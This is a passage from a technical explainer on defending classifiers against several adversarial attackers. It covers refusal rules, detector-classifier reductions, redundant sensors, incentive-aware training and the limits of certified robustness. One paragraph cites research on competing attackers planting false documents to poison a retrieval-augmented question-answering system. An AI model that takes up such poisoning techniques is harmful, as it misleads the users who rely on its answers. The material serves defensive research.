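The designer can hedge by using the vertical coordinate on a random share $s$ of inputs and the horizontal coordinate on the rest. The error is then $0.9-0.8s$ at the present frequencies and $s$ after a complete switch to B.

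| Share $s$ | Error with 90% A | Error with 100% B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% | 75% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

For each point gained at the present frequencies, the system loses 1.25 points after a complete switch. A designer who cares only about expected error should defend only against A if the chance of such a switch is below 44%, because A then remains the likelier attacker overall. A designer who must guarantee a maximum error should ignore the frequencies.

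For real data, the linear program for the average error can include the attackers' frequencies. The weight of each attacker's copy of an example is the example's probability times that attacker's frequency.

### Refusing to answer

If the classifier refuses to answer at (1, 0) and (0, 1), neither attacker can cause a wrong answer, but each can force a refusal on every input it alters. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for a refusal, refusing is better than guessing at these points when $c$ is below one half. Refusal is practical for a bank, which can cheaply phone a customer about a doubtful payment. It is less practical for a car, which cannot ask the driver to read every road sign, and an attacker who wants to stop the car may only need to cause refusals.

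Allowing the classifier to refuse also changes which overlaps matter. Suppose it must answer unaltered inputs correctly but may refuse altered ones. Two examples then conflict only if the attackers can turn one into the unaltered form of the other, since the classifier can refuse everything in between. For two attackers with norm limits, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of changes each can make, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the examples.

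| Arrangement | Conflict if it must answer | Conflict if it may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| one attacker per input | $\delta$ in $2S_1$, $2S_2$ or $S_1+S_2$ | $\delta$ in $S_1$ or $S_2$ |
| shared budget | $\delta$ in $2\beta S_1+2(1-\beta)S_2$ for some $\beta$ | $\delta$ in $\beta S_1+(1-\beta)S_2$ for some $\beta$ |
| in turn, full budgets | $\delta$ in $2S_1+2S_2$ | $\delta$ in $S_1+S_2$ |

In the last two rows, refusing has the same effect as halving every radius. In the first row it does more, because the cross-conflicts disappear. (These conditions follow from the definitions. They treat the data set as complete, whereas a deployed classifier cannot refuse every input it has not seen before.)

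Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the factor of two holds for any distribution and any measure of distance. Take a detector, meaning a classifier that may refuse, and suppose it withstands changes up to a distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that always answers and withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$, with no higher robust error:

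1. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier copies its answer.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for another input that the detector accepts, and copies the answer given there.

The search always succeeds on examples where the detector is robust, because the original input is within range. Every other input within range is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance. The search is far too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$.

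Designers can check a claim about a detector by comparing the classifier it implies with the best known classifiers. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best classifiers of 2021 reached about 79% at that limit without extra data. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

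Tramèr adds that the trade-off between attack types also applies to detectors. That is true if the attackers can share a budget on one input, but not if only one of them acts on each input. In the Gaussian task with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.04 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 2, every classifier has an average error of at least one half. Consider a detector that answers only when the strong feature and the sum of the weak features point to the same class. It fails on about 7% of clean inputs, nearly always by refusing. On the other 93%, each attacker can reverse only one of the two kinds of evidence, which almost always leads to a refusal and not a wrong answer. This remains true at twice the radii. Tramèr's construction breaks down here because its search can combine one attacker's change with the other's, and the result may be out of reach for both. (This is a direct calculation, not a published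 result.)

Letting the classifier refuse to answer can help a great deal against attackers who act separately, but not when A and B act in turn, because they can then move (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the classifier has to answer.

A system can decide when to refuse by training a specialist for each possible attacker and answering only if they all agree. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies this rule for a defender who knows only a list of possible perturbation types. In the two-point example, the specialists agree at both clean points and disagree at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The system can give a wrong answer only if the specialist for the true attacker is wrong, so it avoids the problem with cascades, where an attacker can change which specialist answers. If three specialists each have a robust error of 2% against their own attacker,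 the system gives a wrong answer or refuses a clean input in at most 6% of cases. The paper also proves that some tasks are learnable only if the learner can refuse, even when a learner that cannot refuse has access to a perfect attack program.

### How much evidence it takes to force a wrong answer

Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, study a detector that receives many readings and can refuse to answer. The readings come from one of two known distributions, and there may be an attacker who can replace a fraction of them. A refusal counts as an error only when there is no attack. Their detector answers if the observed frequencies are close enough to one of the two distributions and refuses otherwise. Requiring a closer match makes wrong answers under attack rarer but makes refusals more common when there is no attack. Once the designer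 has fixed how fast the two error rates without an attack fall as the number of readings grows, there is no further trade-off between the two error rates under attack.

This result shows how much refusing helps in the earlier sensor example, where a sensor reads 1 with probability 90% if the signal is present and 10% if it is absent. The table gives the fraction of readings that an attacker who knows the truth must control. If the centre may refuse, all four error rates can fall exponentially with the number of readings as long as the attacker controls less than the fraction in the last column.

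| Which readings the attacker controls | To blind a centre that must answer | To force wrong answers from one that may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| a random selection | 44% | 89% |
| its own choice, after seeing them all | 40% | 80% |

A much smaller fraction can force refusals. Managoli and colleagues do not consider detectors that must keep answering until tampering exceeds some level, as many real systems would need to.

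Attackers can force errors even on a system that learns when to refuse inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers a learner that receives $T$ inputs one at a time. For every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some attacker can force either on the order of $T^\alpha$ wrong answers or on the order of $T^{1-\alpha}$ needless refusals. Ignoring constants, no learner can guarantee that both stay below about 1,000 over a million inputs. The paper's method guarantees at most about 32,000 of each when the two are balanced, so a better method may exist.

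### Adding evidence that no single attacker can reach

Suppose the designer adds a third coordinate that also equals the class, so that the points become (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If no attacker can alter this third coordinate, the classifier can rely on it alone and make no errors.

The new coordinate helps even if a third attacker controls it. As long as only one attacker acts on each input, two of the three coordinates stay correct, and a majority vote makes no errors. Two attackers who alter the same input can outvote the remaining coordinate. The designer could instead have the classifier answer only when all three coordinates agree. Causing a wrong answer would then take all three attackers, but any one of them could force a refusal.

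Using several input sources requires extra hardware, and the benefit depends on keeping the sources independent. Two identical cameras side by side may both misread the same sticker, and then they count as one coordinate. The sensor thresholds given earlier show how many compromised sources a larger system can tolerate.

### Using what attackers want

The limit of one half assumes that the attackers gain from every mistake. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. If A and B alter only class 0 inputs, every class 1 input stays at (1, 1), and a classifier that answers class 1 only when both coordinates are above one half makes no errors. If the attackers also alter class 1 inputs, the error rises to one half, which is no worse than guessing, but all of the errors fall on class 1.

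Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, design classifiers around attackers' gains and losses. In their model, attackers create malicious inputs, such as fraudulent payments, and the defender decides which inputs to flag. An attacker of type $i$ gains $U_i^u(v)$ if input $v$ gets through and loses $U_i^d(v)$ if the defender flags it. The defender knows how common each type is but not which type is behind a given input. The best strategy is to flag $v$ with probability

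$$\pi(v)=\max\Big\{0,\;\max_i\frac{U_i^u(v)-G_i}{U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v)}\Big\}.$$

This is the lowest probability that keeps the expected gain of every type $i$ at or below a cap $G_i$. The defender sets the caps by weighing losses from fraud against the cost of blocking honest customers.

In Roussillon and Loiseau's credit-card example, a fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing otherwise. To cap the fraudster's expected gain at €70, the classifier flags a €700 payment with probability 90% and a €140 payment with probability 50%. Using data on 284,807 real transactions, they found that the best probability of flagging a €700 payment fell from about 90% to about 10% as false alarms became more expensive.

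Having several attackers is less of a problem here than in the two-point example, because "fraud" is the correct label for all of them. Additional attacker types can raise the number of false alarms but cannot create cross-conflicts with one another. The caps also limit the damage if the defender has misjudged how common each type is, because even if every attacker is of type $i$, each expects to gain at most $G_i$.

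*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes training image classifiers only against the mistakes an attacker would want. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, attackers gained only if the network mistook an animal for a vehicle or vice versa.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Against these attackers | Against attackers who want any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| against the mistakes they want | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
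| against any mistake | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

A correct assumption about the attackers raises accuracy under attack by 6 points and a wrong one can lower it by 12, so the designer must be correct about two-thirds of the time for the assumption to help on average. The risk depends on the task. On German traffic signs, training the same type of network against swaps between signs of the same kind raised accuracy against those swaps from 55.4% to 64.9%, and against attackers who wanted any mistake from 53.9% to 61.7%.

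*Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers with different aims reduce each other's success when they plant false documents in a question-answering system. A designer should not rely on this, because one method still succeeded over 80% of the time with four attackers present, and the answer is wrong whichever attacker wins.

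### Whether certificates support a security claim

Researchers disagree about how useful certificates are in real systems. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certificates as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks keep breaking new defences. A proof covers even attacks not yet invented, if they stay within the stated limit. A deployed system can refuse any input that it cannot certify. If an input altered within the limit passes this check, it gets the same answer as the original, because the original lies within the certified distance of the altered version. Mangal and colleagues regard robustness to norm-limited attacks as a minimum requirement for critical systems, not as a complete defence.

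Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates guarantee less than users assume. A wrong answer can also be certified, and an attacker can evade a certificate by switching to another norm. They add that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that talk of guarantees may create security risks. *Certified but Fooled Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* (2026) shows on ImageNet that imperceptible changes can cause a wrong answer and give it a large certified radius.

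A misclassified image can have a valid robustness certificate. If the original image was classified correctly, a misclassified version with a valid certified radius $r$ must be more than $r$ away from it, even when people cannot see the changes. A system that faces several attackers needs certificates that cover the union of the attackers' perturbation sets. Calling the system "secure" requires a further argument that real attackers stay within that union.

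The program that issues the certificates can also fail. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in a published certifier. One lets whoever chooses a model's initial weights obtain false certificates, even if the model then goes through robust training. Another comes from rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

Checking each input after deployment also takes time. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares methods on a network with one hidden layer. The tightest method certified 86% of inputs but took about five and a half hours per image. The quickest method to match that rate took 45 minutes, and a faster one took 19 seconds but certified only 52%. Mangal and colleagues therefore recommend training networks so that a fast, less exact method can certify them.

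### Planning for attacks not on the list

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that designers should expect their list of attackers to be incomplete. The best defence in their earlier benchmark had an accuracy of 3.3% against the worst attack. They propose judging a defence by both how well it resists attacks and how well it recovers from them. The designer sets a maximum error for clean inputs, another for known attacks, a higher one for new attacks, and a deadline for bringing a new attack's error down to the level for known ones. In the most demanding version, the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive after deployment, with no description of the attack.

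The case for setting a recovery deadline is strong when the errors come from the model's training, since retraining can then reduce them. It is weaker when a new attacker creates cross-conflicts with an old one. If a classifier already resists attacker A and a conflicting attacker B appears, retraining cannot bring the union error below one half, so the system would miss any deadline. A recovery plan therefore needs an option besides retraining, such as a refusal rule or a spare sensor that the designer can switch on.

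### A procedure for designers

1. **List the attackers and their radii.** State what each one can alter, and whether they act separately, share a budget or act in turn. Decide which changes should also change the correct answer, and leave those out.

2. **Check for cross-conflicts.** Run the pairwise tests on a sample of examples from different classes. Record which conflicts one attacker can create alone and which need two.

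3. **Estimate the floor.** Solve the linear program of Dai and colleagues on held-out data, for each attacker separately and for the arrangement from step 1. Subtract the sampling margin, and treat a result of 0 as weak evidence.

4. **Choose which assumption to change.** If the floor is well below the target error and the model's error is well above it, work on training and data first. If the floor itself is too high, its source decides the remedy. Suppose the floors are 1% for A, 2% for B and 8% for the union. Without cross-conflicts the union's floor would be at most 3%, so identifying the attacker could remove most of the error, as could refusals if the attackers act separately. If A's floor alone were 8%, identifying A would not help, and the designer would need refusals, new evidence or a well-founded assumption about A's aims.

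5. **Report the union error.** The average error, which Tramèr and Boneh consider less suitable for security, can hide a complete failure against one attacker. Report refusals separately for clean and attacked inputs, and attack the whole system, including any router, detector or refusal rule.
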